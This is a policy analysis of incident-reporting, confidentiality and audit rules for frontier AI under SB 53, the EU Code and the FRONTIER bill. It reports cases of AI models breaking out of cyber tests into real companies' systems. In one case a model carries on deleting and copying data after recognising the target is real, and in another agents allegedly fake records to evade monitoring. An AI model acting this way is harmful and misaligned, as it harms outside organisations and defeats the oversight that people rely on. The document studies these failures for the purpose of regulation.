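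| Deception in a test designed to provoke it | No | No | Only if it leads to a listed harm or breach | No | Yes, if it indicates behaviour in use |
| Near misses | No | No | Only as patterns linked to a serious incident | No | Yes, if luck or an outsider prevented harm |
| Period starts | Discovery | Determination or reasonable belief | Awareness of the model's involvement | Facts that support a reasonable belief | Knowledge or reasonable belief |
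| First deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 72 hours | 7 days |
| Imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate rule | 24 hours | Faster, as Commerce decides |
| Follow-up | Optional | Optional | Every four weeks, then a final report | Amendments "as necessary" | Required when important new facts emerge |

### The break-ins of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the escape from an internal test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began checking its own hacking tests for similar cases two days later. It went through 141,006 test runs and by 24 July had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets on a closed network,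 but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected to the internet.

Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July but could reach only two of them at first. Neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic published its account on 30 July.

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It found the incident while collecting records for METR's planned review of the other three. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

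Other developers had similar incidents. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered a real company's systems during a test, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google confirmed the same about its Gemini model, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). CNA reported in September that outside researchers had identified further incidents allegedly involving OpenAI's agents.

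According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

### Whether the law would have required a report

The most damaging of Anthropic's first three incidents involved the model Claude Opus 4.7. It mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It continued even after recognising that the company was real. This example assumes that all five texts had been in force and had covered this model.

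California's SB 53 would almost certainly not have required a report, and neither would the RAISE Act, which uses the same definition. Nobody took any weights, nobody was injured, and Anthropic found no attempt by its models to conceal their actions. OpenAI's case comes closer to requiring a report, because the outside reviewers found faked records. If OpenAI's agents faked them to get around its monitoring, and if this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, SB 53's deception rule would apply.

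Under the EU Code, a signatory would probably have had to report the Opus 4.7 incident by 29 July, five days after Anthropic found it. The company could have argued that the breach wasn't serious, though bulk copying and deletion of a stranger's data would have made this difficult. It could not have argued that tests are exempt, because the Code covers a model's entire lifecycle.

The AI Incident Reporting bill would probably have required a report by 31 July, even though Anthropic could have pointed out that the test was designed to make the model break into computers. The test was not designed to make it attack a real company, and a model that carries on after recognising a real target might do so again outside a test.

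Under the FRONTIER bill, whether Anthropic had to report the incidents depends on whether it had lost control of a model. In July the company thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure in how the models behaved, since the models had been told to attack and didn't know where they were. On that view, it could have decided it had nothing to report. By September it had changed its mind and described two kinds of misaligned behaviour: biased reasoning about whether the targets were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task. The bill's 72-hour reporting deadline would have passed on 27 July, more than a month before Anthropic published this analysis.

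A reporting duty should apply whenever *a model gains access to a computer system without the permission of the system's owner*, regardless of why the model did it. An engineer can check for this against a log in an afternoon, while working out why a model misbehaved can take weeks. This trigger would have covered the break-ins involving all four companies' models, without anyone having to decide whether the company had lost control.

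The public learned about the Opus 4.7 incident from Anthropic's post of 30 July, which mentions no report to a regulator. Anthropic had looked for such incidents only because OpenAI had published its own, and it found the fourth only because it had agreed to an outside review. If OpenAI had not published its incident, the companies whose systems the models entered might still not know. A shorter deadline wouldn't have helped with the January incident, since Anthropic didn't discover it until August. A reporting law also needs to require developers to search their test records, at least after another company reports a similar failure.

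Anthropic's change of mind is a good argument for compulsory follow-up. An official who had read only the July account would have concluded that developers mainly needed to fix their test set-ups, but the September account also gives reason to worry about the models.

### Ortega's alternative

Each of the five texts applies one definition to all developers. Ortega proposes instead that each developer write down in advance what would count as an incident for its own model.

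Before releasing a frontier model to the public, the developer would write a *national security case*, a safety case limited to threats such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. It starts with a broad claim, for example that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable cyber threat. More specific claims support the broad claim, such as that the model can't help a certain kind of attacker with a certain kind of attack, and each needs evidence that others can verify. Any event that weakens a claim is an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency of it immediately, no later than 24 hours after discovering it.

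Suppose an engineer discovers that the filter and the monitoring team in Model A's safety case share a weakness, so that together they miss 5% of dangerous biology requests rather than the 0.5% Developer X claimed. No one has been hurt, nothing has been stolen, and the model's behavior hasn't changed, but the main argument for releasing it no longer holds. Ortega's rule would require a report within a day, while SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER bill wouldn't require one at all.

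The Frontier Model Forum worries that trivial reports could hide serious ones. It also warns that companies will interpret a vague definition differently, which makes their reports hard to compare.

Ortega's proposal is vulnerable to both problems. It doesn't specify how much a claim must be weakened, so a single forbidden answer that gets past the filter could count as an incident. The developer also writes the claims, so a company that claims little will rarely have anything to report. If Developer X claimed only that its safeguards were "reasonable", hardly any event would weaken that claim.

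Putting numbers in the claims would solve much of this. If Developer X has claimed a miss rate of 0.5% and customers make 10,000 dangerous requests in a month, about 50 misses are consistent with the claim. The developer wouldn't need to report 55 misses, but it would need to report 500. It could set the threshold in advance, for example by committing to report any month with more than 75 misses. To make companies comparable, the agency could list the claims that every national security case must contain.

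Another gap, which Ortega acknowledges, is that the proposal covers only models the public can already use. It would not have covered Anthropic's four incidents, which all happened in the kind of test the company runs before release. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write national security cases for internal use as well, and after 2026 that extension looks essential.

### How many reports a broad trigger produces

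Whether the Frontier Model Forum is right about too many reports depends on what share of serious and other anomalies a reporting trigger catches. Suppose that developers notice 10,000 anomalies, of which 20 are serious. A broad trigger catches 95% of the serious ones and 5% of the rest, while a narrow trigger catches 60% and 0.1%.

| | Broad trigger | Narrow trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Serious anomalies reported | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
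| Other anomalies reported | 499 of 9,980 | 10 of 9,980 |
| Total reports | 518 | 22 |
| Share of reports that are serious | 3.7% | 55% |
| Serious anomalies missed | 1 | 8 |

The broad trigger finds seven more serious cases than the narrow trigger, which misses eight, but it produces 496 more reports, or about 71 for each extra case. If an official needs half an hour to read a report, each extra serious case takes about 35 hours to find. That time is well spent if even one of those cases could have ended in a catastrophe. The narrow trigger still looks far more efficient to an official, because more than half of its reports are worth reading and the official never sees the cases it misses.

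If the 10,000 anomalies are a year's total for the whole industry, 518 reports a year is manageable, and slightly fewer than the US nuclear regulator expects to receive by telephone. But if each of five companies notices 10,000 anomalies a week, the broad trigger would produce about 135,000 reports a year, and the Forum's warning would be correct. Companies that run many thousands of agents could reach such numbers, especially under a definition that covers every attempt to open a forbidden folder.

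The government can also split reporting into two steps. Developers send a short notice under the broad trigger, and officials request a full report only when a notice looks serious. Suppose officials flag 90% of the serious notices and wrongly flag 10% of the others. Companies would then write about 67 full reports instead of 518, and about 17 of them would cover serious incidents, five more than under the narrow trigger. Letting developers combine similar incidents in one report, as the EU Code does, would reduce the number further.

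The percentages in this example are invented, and nobody outside the companies can replace them with real ones. This is a reason to start with a fairly broad trigger and review it after a year. Officials who receive too many trivial reports can see which triggers produce them and remove those triggers, but if a trigger is too narrow, they have no comparable way to find out what they are missing.

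The Forum's preferred solution, sharing near misses voluntarily, would probably lead companies to report some of the eight missed cases. OpenAI and Anthropic published their incidents in the summer of 2026 without a clear legal duty to do so, which is some evidence that voluntary sharing can work. But those incidents had outside victims, who might have gone public themselves, and a company has much less reason to volunteer an incident that nobody else could discover.

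### A first notice and a follow-up

California's reporting form only has to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. An official who received just these wouldn't know whether the danger was over or whether the victims had been told. Reports under the EU Code include much more, and Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025) describes a form whose fields follow the Code.

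The sample below combines these requirements. The incident and the companies are invented. Developer X has postponed the release of Model A but still uses it internally. On the afternoon of 9 November 2026, a monitor shows that an agent running the model has entered a supplier's server. Developer X sends the first notice 20 hours later and the follow-up after two weeks.

| Field | First notice, 10 November 2026 | Follow-up, 24 November 2026 |
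|---|---|---|
| Contact | R. Okafor, chief risk officer, with direct phone number | Same |
| Model and use | Model A, version A-3; internal use only | Same |
| When we learned of it | 9 November, 14:40, from a monitoring alert | Same |
| When it happened | Ended 9 November, 14:55; start unknown | 6 November, 22:15, to 9 November, 14:55 |
| What happened | An agent on a coding task entered a server of Supplier Y without permission | It also entered a server of Supplier Z |
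| Why we are reporting it | A model gained access to an outside system without the owner's permission | Same |
| Known harm | None confirmed; Supplier Y is checking | The agent copied about 200 customer records from Supplier Z; we have found no sign that they went further |
| Is it still going on? | No; we stopped the agent and cut off outside access for all similar agents | No; outside access remains off |
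| Model weights | No sign of access in the past 24 hours of logs | No sign of access since 1 November |
| Whom we have told | Supplier Y, 9 November, 16:10 | Supplier Z, 13 November; it is contacting its customers |
| Cause | Not known | A wrong setting left outside access open; the agent also ignored a message that the server was private |
| **What we do not know** | **Whether other agents did the same; when this began** | **Why the agent ignored the message; whether earlier versions would** |
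| What we ask of the government | Nothing yet | Warn other developers that use the same agent software to check this setting |
| **Corrections** | **None** | **We first reported one server. There were two.** |

The first notice took one person about half an hour to write, because it leaves the cause blank.

Neither version explains how the agent got into the servers, so a leak of the notice wouldn't help anyone repeat the attack. An official who needs that information can ask for it through a more secure channel.

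A company's lawyers may worry about the entry on the ignored message because it suggests that the model was partly at fault. The European Commission has stated that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which adds that it is not yet known whether this will hold in practice. Without such protection, the follow-up would probably mention only the wrong setting. Other developers would then correct the setting without testing whether their own agents ignore such messages.

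## Protecting reports and deciding who may read them

By late November 2026, the hypothetical Developer X has sent the government a record of Model A, a file on a flaw in water-treatment software, and an incident report in which it admits that its agent ignored a warning. If four other companies have filed similar reports, one government office holds documents that together describe weaknesses across the industry.

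### What a collection of reports puts at risk

A spy would have to break into five companies to collect this material from them, but might need only one break-in to get the government's copy. In January 2024 an intruder entered a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, the intruder installed a hidden control program on a device and used it several times over two days. CISA found no sign that data had left the system. The agency had encrypted the files, and the intruder couldn't reach the keys. CISA didn't name the intruder, but CPO Magazine notes that Chinese state hackers had been exploiting the same Ivanti flaws since January.

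The law behind the chemical security programme had lapsed in July 2023, so CISA had spent six months storing plans it could no longer require or enforce. An AI reporting law should set a date for deleting old reports, or at least for moving them offline.

Leaks can also help competitors. A rival that learned how much compute Developer X's new training method saves would know which line of research to copy. An official who had read this in a report could pass it on from memory after taking a job at that rival.

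The company also has reason to fear the report's intended readers. Kolt and colleagues list fears of lawsuits, bad publicity and reporting candidly while competitors stay silent. Officials might also use a report for something unrelated to safety. If Developer X listed the staff who can copy Model A's weights, and immigration officers used the list to check visas, the company would name as few people as possible in later reports.

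### Protective tools and their costs

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. This duty doesn't cover incident reports, though the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER bill covers both. Such limits reduce leaks, but they can also hide patterns. If three analysts each read a different company's reports, nobody may notice an attacker who has approached all three companies.

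**Exemption from public-records requests.** California exempts incident reports, summaries of internal-use risks and reports from employees from public-records requests. The legislature said that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The FRONTIER bill expressly exempts only independent verifiers' assessments of the largest developers. To withhold Developer X's incident reports, officials would have to rely on general federal exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information, and might have to defend each refusal in court. The lack of an express exemption for incident reports looks like an oversight, and adding one sentence to the bill would fix it.

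Classifying a report brings strict handling rules and criminal penalties, but it shuts out anyone without a clearance. That could include state officials, the staff of a water plant and many of the engineers who would have to repair Model A. It is better to leave the company's report unclassified and classify only what the government adds, such as its view of which foreign agency stole a file. The FRONTIER bill takes a similar approach to notifying Congress of emergency orders, using an unclassified document with a classified annex if necessary.

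**Secure submission.** Kolt and colleagues argue that developers should protect reports in transit as carefully as they protect sensitive information internally. The government office also needs to protect the files well after they arrive, because if Developer X can keep out criminal gangs and the office can't, the gangs will target the office. Encryption takes time to set up, so a company needs a working encrypted channel before its first emergency. An urgent first notice by telephone should leave out anything that would help an attacker.

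### Protected Critical Infrastructure Information

In 2002, Congress created the best-known US scheme for confidential security reports to persuade owners of power grids, water systems and similar facilities to tell the government about the facilities' weaknesses. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information* (2006) protects information that a company submits voluntarily to CISA's programme office, if the company states that it expects protection and certifies that the information isn't customarily public. Protection starts when the office receives the information and continues unless the office decides it doesn't qualify.

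In return, the information is exempt from federal, state and local public-records laws, and agencies may not use it for "collateral regulatory purposes". Under the U.S. Code, if the company submitted the information in good faith, nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. A federal employee who knowingly leaks it faces up to a year in prison and must be fired.

The exceptions keep the scheme from being used to hide information. Officials can use the information to investigate a crime, and can give it to Congress, the Government Accountability Office and the department's inspector general. CISA can also use it to warn the public if it takes care to conceal the source.

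Developer X could probably use this scheme for the water-treatment flaw, which concerns the security of critical infrastructure, but would struggle to use it for Model A's biology tests. The scheme excludes information that the Department of Homeland Security has compelled a company to submit, and it doesn't protect a report filed only with the Commerce Department.

Two of its rules would work badly for AI. Once CISA has validated the information, protection ends only if the company asks or if the information turns out to have been public when submitted, so a weakness that Developer X repairs in 2027 could still be secret in 2047. The ban on regulatory use is also a problem, because compulsory AI reports are largely meant to help officials decide what rules to make. An AI law should instead list the permitted uses, such as testing models, warning possible victims, writing safety rules and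 enforcing the reporting law itself, and leave out uses such as immigration checks.

The cyber reporting law CIRCIA shows that compulsory reports can also get protection. Once its final rule takes effect, the reports will be exempt from public-records requests and inadmissible in court. Agencies generally won't be able to punish a company using information they got only from its report.

### NASA's confidential aviation reports

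The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants pilots to report their mistakes, but it can also suspend their licences. So in 1975 it arranged for the reports to go to NASA, which cannot punish pilots. Air traffic controllers, mechanics and flight attendants can report too.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA protects the identities of people who submit reports. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA may use the strip to call the reporter with questions, then stamps it with the time and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy. NASA also deletes other details that could identify people, and quickly passes on anything urgent. The FAA has promised not to ask for reporters' identities, and in 2021 it stated that no breach of confidentiality had occurred under NASA's management.

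The receipt is valuable because a pilot who has broken a rule can use it to avoid a fine or suspension. The FAA can still find that the pilot committed a violation, but it waives the penalty if all of these conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA hasn't found the pilot guilty of another violation in the previous five years;
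- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot should have known about it.

NASA does not keep reports of crimes and accidents confidential, and warns that it forwards them to the responsible agencies with the reporter's name. The FAA can also investigate a violation that it hears about from someone else. The scheme originally gave broader immunity, but the FAA came to think this hindered enforcement and narrowed it in 1979.

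Anonymity works for pilots because there are hundreds of thousands of them, but it would work much less well for the handful of companies that build frontier models. Kolt and colleagues accept that readers may be able to identify a developer from the evaluations in its report. They would therefore anonymise some reports for other developers and outside experts but give the government the company's name.

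NASA's model suits individual employees better. An engineer at Developer X who left a network connection open by mistake may be afraid to tell a manager, but could report it to an outside body that can't punish anyone. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, who also enforces the law. This may suit a whistleblower who wants the company investigated, but it won't appeal to someone reporting their own mistake.

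### Redaction under SB 53 and the FRONTIER bill

Both texts let a developer black out parts of the documents it has to publish.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER bill |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted grounds | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | The same, plus the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" |
| Must the developer describe and justify each cut? | Yes, as far as the reason for the cut allows | Yes |
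| How long must it keep the full text? | Five years | At least five years |
| Does the regulator receive the full text? | Not automatically | Yes |

The last row matters most because it affects whether officials can check what a developer has redacted. In California, Developer X could black out an embarrassing test result, call it a trade secret and keep the original in its own files. An official who suspected this would first have to find a way to get the original. Under the bill, the under secretary of commerce would already have it and could compare the two versions.

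But the bill contradicts itself on the outside audits that large developers must commission every year. Its general rule on redactions would send the under secretary an unredacted copy of anything the developer publishes in redacted form. The audit clause requires only a redacted copy, and lets the under secretary request only a redacted version. The sponsors should apply the general rule to audits, because an audit report is where a company would most want to hide something.

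The extra ground is also too broad. Nearly every safeguard is a "risk-prevention mechanism", so a company could remove most of what the public needs to know about its precautions. SB 53 requires each cut to be necessary, but the bill's general rule has no such test. The bill limits cuts to what is "reasonably necessary" in the separate assessments of the largest developers. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general can also challenge a cut in those assessments, and the under secretary must review it within 30 days. These protections should also apply to other reports.

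A useful justification for a redaction states what kind of information is missing and why. The public version of Model A's record left out an unrepaired weakness in its biology safeguards without indicating that anything had been removed. If Developer X published that record as its transparency report, it should add a line such as "We removed two sentences about a safeguard because they could help someone get around it. We will review this cut on 1 March 2027." Readers would learn that something is missing but not which safeguard to attack. The label "confidential business information" would tell them much less. The law firm ZwillGen warns companies that excessive trade-secret redactions can undercut their disclosures.

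Five years may also be too short. If Developer X publishes a report in October 2026 and still sells Model A in 2032, it could already have destroyed the only full copy in California. The bill has a better rule for audit reports, which developers must keep for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

### One agency, or several

Kolt and colleagues suggest sending cyber information to a cybersecurity agency and biological information to a biosecurity agency, since either might misread reports outside its expertise. But each agency that keeps its own copy gives thieves another target.

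Under the FRONTIER bill, state attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks. If all 50 states opted in, 51 offices would hold copies, including the Commerce Department. If each office had an independent 2% chance of a serious breach each year, the yearly chance of at least one breach would be about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵¹), compared with 2% for a single office. The 2% is invented, but at any realistic rate the risk would rise steeply as more offices held copies. One federal store that state officials could log in to would avoid most of this increase, though a break-in there would expose everything.

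The bill's need-to-know duty also binds only the under secretary, so a report protected at the federal level could still be released under a state's public-records law. The critical infrastructure scheme normally requires states to sign an agreement before they receive anything. They promise to resist disclosure under their own laws and to get the company's consent before sharing the information further. The bill's opt-in should have the same condition.

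California can send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. It must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, but the law doesn't require recipients to promise to keep the reports confidential. California's public-records exemption also doesn't bind federal agencies.

California can reduce the number of copies of a report by accepting compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule, even if that rule doesn't require companies to send anything to California. Tran (2025) calls this "cooperative AI federalism" in *Governing Frontier AI*, and it partly answers the complaint from OpenAI, Meta and Google that SB 53 would mean duplicate reports. The July text of the FRONTIER bill would go further and stop states from imposing their own reporting duties. A single filing is easier to protect, but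 if the federal office ignored a report, state officials might never see it. A good compromise would be one filing that both governments can read.

### Foreign governments

Neither text has a specific rule on sharing reports with foreign governments, although attacks and software flaws cross borders. If British water plants use the software that Model A broke into, British officials need the warning as much as American ones do, but not the transcript of the attack or Developer X's security plan.

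A sensible default would be to tell trusted governments about the danger and the remedy, and to ask the company before sharing more. Those governments should agree not to pass the information on without permission. When lives are at risk, officials should be able to share more without the company's consent.

### Other developers

Under a rule that Kolt and colleagues call *reciprocity*, only developers who contribute reports may receive them. This gives companies a reason to take part and stops free-riders. In a voluntary scheme, companies could also pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith.

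The first of the rule's two weaknesses is security. Kolt and colleagues expect governments and outside experts to be able to protect what they receive, but under the rule a developer only has to contribute reports. A company with poor security, or one that a hostile state controls, could submit a few harmless reports and receive descriptions of everyone else's weak points. Members should also have to meet a security standard, and government should not share the most dangerous details with them.

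Reciprocity also excludes many potential victims, because they have nothing to contribute. Hugging Face, for example, doesn't compete at the frontier, yet OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Reciprocity is fair for detailed lessons, but urgent warnings should go to anyone in danger.

The Frontier Model Forum already runs an information-sharing scheme among its members, which *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025) describes as voluntary. The Forum plans to share some material that is too sensitive to publish, and to make its work compatible with incident reporting, according to its *Progress Update* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of how members implement and use the agreement unclear. This is a drawback of confidentiality, because outsiders can't tell whether members use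 the scheme often or hardly at all.

### Candour and negligence

Kolt and colleagues suggest *safe harbours*, rules that protect companies from liability for taking part in reporting. With that protection, Developer X's lawyers would have less reason to cut the sentence about the ignored warning. NASA has received more than a million aviation reports, which offers some support for the idea, though nobody can say how many it would have received with confidentiality alone.

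The argument against protecting reports is that it can reward carelessness. Suppose Supplier Z's customers sue Developer X because Developer X's agent copied their records. If the law shields everything in the report, Developer X could put its most damaging evidence there and leave the customers without evidence to show a judge. Developers might also spend less on prevention if they expected a prompt report to excuse them.

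CIRCIA offers a way to reconcile these concerns. It keeps the report out of court, along with documents that a company created solely to prepare it, but it doesn't protect other evidence of the same events. The customers couldn't quote Developer X's report, but they could demand the agent's original logs, which would show the same ignored message. They would have to work harder to prove their case, but the company would still pay damages if it had been negligent.

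NASA's conditions would limit the protection further, because a developer could lose it by reporting late, knowingly leaving out important facts or repeating a failure it had promised to fix. No safe harbour should cover deliberate wrongdoing. If regulators can still order repairs, a company can't avoid making changes just by admitting a problem.

The FRONTIER bill gives its broadest protection to independent verifiers instead. A licensed verifier would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it had assessed, unless a victim proved by clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work, since one catastrophe could bankrupt them. But a careless verifier would pay victims nothing, and the bill would give no special protection to a developer's candid report. Capping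 the damages that verifiers owe would remove the threat of bankruptcy and still give them a reason to be careful.

### Secrecy and weak oversight

Secrecy can protect a regulator as well as a company. If the Commerce Department received 40 incident reports and left 30 unread, the public would have no easy way to find out. The annual reports required by SB 53 and the FRONTIER bill wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem, because both cover only incidents that officials have reviewed. A large backlog could make incidents look rarer than they were.

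California's first annual report could come as early as January 2027, and the federal one would be due by January 2028. Both must be anonymised, which will be difficult with so few companies. If only two companies had reported incidents, each could subtract its own and learn about the other's.

Regulators should also publish how many reports they received, how long it took to read them and how often they rejected a redaction. These figures would show whether the office is doing its job without revealing how to attack a model. Congressional committees and auditors should be able to read the originals, as they can under the critical infrastructure scheme, because statistics can't show whether officials understood what they read.

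### Three versions of one incident report

In this invented example, the follow-up report that Developer X filed on 24 November contains enough information for three versions. The regulator gets its version that day, and other developers get theirs on 25 November. The public version appears on 2 December, which gives the other developers a week to check their systems before then.

| | Regulator | Other developers | Public |
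|---|---|---|---|
| Who reported it | Developer X, with a contact name | "A frontier developer" | Developer X |
| What happened | An agent running Model A entered servers of Suppliers Y and Z without permission, 6 to 9 November | An agent on a coding task entered two outside servers without permission | An AI agent entered two suppliers' servers without permission in early November |
| How it got in | Full account in a separate encrypted file | The type of weakness and the log entries to look for | Left out |
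| Harm | It copied about 200 customer records from Supplier Z; no sign that they went further | It copied customer records | It copied about 200 customer records; the supplier is contacting those affected |
| Cause | The exact setting, who changed it and when; the agent also ignored a message that the server was private | The name of the setting and how to correct it; the agent also ignored a message that the server was private | A wrong setting; the agent also ignored a message that the server was private |
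| Model weights | No sign of access since 1 November; list of the logs checked | Left out | No sign of access |
| Still unknown | Why the agent ignored the message; whether earlier versions would | The same, with a test that other developers can run | Why the agent ignored the message |
| What readers should do | Warn other users of the same agent software | Check the setting and run the test | Nothing, unless the supplier contacts them |

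The ignored message appears in all three versions. It's embarrassing for Developer X, but it would help an attacker very little, and without it the public would think the only problem was a wrong setting. The suppliers' names appear only in the regulator's version because other readers don't need them.

The developers' version leaves out the company's name, but the public version gives it a week later. Anyone who reads both will know that Developer X uses the faulty software. In this case the name would probably have come out anyway, since Supplier Z is writing to its customers. But if no outsider knew about the incident and the company had a good reason to stay anonymous, the public version would have to leave out the name too. Whoever prepares the versions should therefore compare them and assume that the other developers will do the same.

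## Checking reports and acting on them

Developer X, an invented company, told the government on 24 November that its agent had copied about 200 customer records and that the company had found no sign of access to Model A's weights since 1 November. Both statements rest on the company's own logs and could be false or incomplete. Even if they are accurate, they might not help an official decide anything.

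### How to find the faults in a report

False figures are easiest to catch when the same activity leaves records elsewhere. Model A's record gives 3.0 × 10^26 operations over 150 days, which matches 58,000 chips each averaging 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. If an invoice showed that Developer X had 80,000 chips, the same calculation would give about 4.1 × 10^26. An official could then ask Developer X about the difference, which might have a good explanation, such as that the other 22,000 chips were serving customers.

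Companies can file incomplete reports in good faith. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains why the company at first found only three of its four break-ins. It had used an AI agent to search the test transcripts, and the agent missed a set from tests that also had internet access. The company discovered the gap while preparing for METR's review. It then ran a wider search, in which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. Because Claude was checking the work of other Claude models, the result would be more convincing if outsiders read a random sample of the transcripts.

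A statement can also be accurate but tell readers very little. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

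Test scores can also mislead. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes the company's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. The model would score well on a test that counts refusals but fail to direct anyone to help.

Follow-up questions are the easiest remedy. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, and METR's questions led to more evidence and revisions. METR (2026) later found that part of Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and updated the review after Anthropic planned changes. But questions only work if the developer answers honestly, and METR said its 2025 practices would not be robust against a developer trying to game the review.

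Access to the model avoids this problem for questions about the model's abilities. An official who reran Model A's hacking test with better tools and more attempts would get 86% instead of the 68% in the first record. Access reveals much less about how the company uses the model internally, but staff can help with that. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in 2026. Robinson said that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough and that the problem went deeper than specific rules, to their culture. An official could not have learned that from a model record. SB 53 requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel for raising such concerns.

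Penalties give a company a reason to check its answers before sending them, though they don't reveal errors themselves. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For Developer X, 3% would be 27 million dollars. The FRONTIER bill sets a maximum of 1 million dollars per violation, with each day counting separately, but its ban on false statements covers only statements in the public report that the developer knows are false. The EU's approach is better for incident reports because its negligence standard also covers a company that never checked what happened.

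### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can both write "we found no problems" after doing very different amounts of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing this difference with four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), based on how much an auditor has to take on trust.

- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly judge a particular system. The paper recommends this as a starting point for all frontier AI.
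- **AAL-2** involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a look at risks across the whole company. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **AAL-3** takes fewer assumptions for granted and covers more of the company's systems and processes. It isn't yet feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out materially significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

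To check Developer X's statement about the weights, an auditor at the first level might read the access logs that the company supplied. At the second level, the auditor could choose which logs to read and interview the security team. The auditor could be confident that nobody had doctored the logs only at the fourth level. Auditors therefore can't yet meet a legal requirement to catch a company that is determined to lie.

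Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true, for example when customers become able to fine-tune a model. They recommend a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry.

### Audits in the FRONTIER bill, California and Illinois

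The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER bill sets out two kinds of outside check, and very large developers would need both.

| | Annual compliance audit | Licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Large developers | Very large developers |
| Question | Has the company followed its own safety framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
| Frequency | Once a year | Continuing, with a report at least every six months |
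| Independence | No financial interest in either direction; pay can't depend on the result | Commerce Department must find the verifier independent before licensing it |
| Who gets the full report | The developer | The developer and the under secretary of commerce, at the same time |
| In an emergency | No special duty | Must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours |

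Developer X is large but not very large, so it would need only the compliance audit. The audit is a weak check if the framework is weak. If Developer X had promised only to "consider" its test results before a release, it could launch Model A after a terrible result and still pass.

The verifier's question is better but much harder to answer. The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would have to weigh, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic, and two competent firms could easily disagree. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the failure and recommended adequate repairs. This rule discourages careless approval, but it also gives verifiers a reason to list every conceivable weakness.

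SB 53 leaves outside review optional. Large developers must describe their approach to using third parties and state how far outside evaluators were involved, but they can comply without involving any, as long as they say so. Illinois SB 315 requires an audit, but the act hasn't taken effect yet, so there are no results to judge. The July text of the federal bill would stop Illinois from enforcing that requirement, though the planned revision may not.

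### RAND's compliance models

An audit also needs a standard to check against and someone who can act when a company fails to meet it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It finds that regimes work less well when they lack a capable lead body, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, or enforcement. It then sketches three compliance regimes for AI security and a fourth option with no compliance regime.

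| Approach | Who would run it | Security | Compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | The General Services Administration | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | An industry consortium | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
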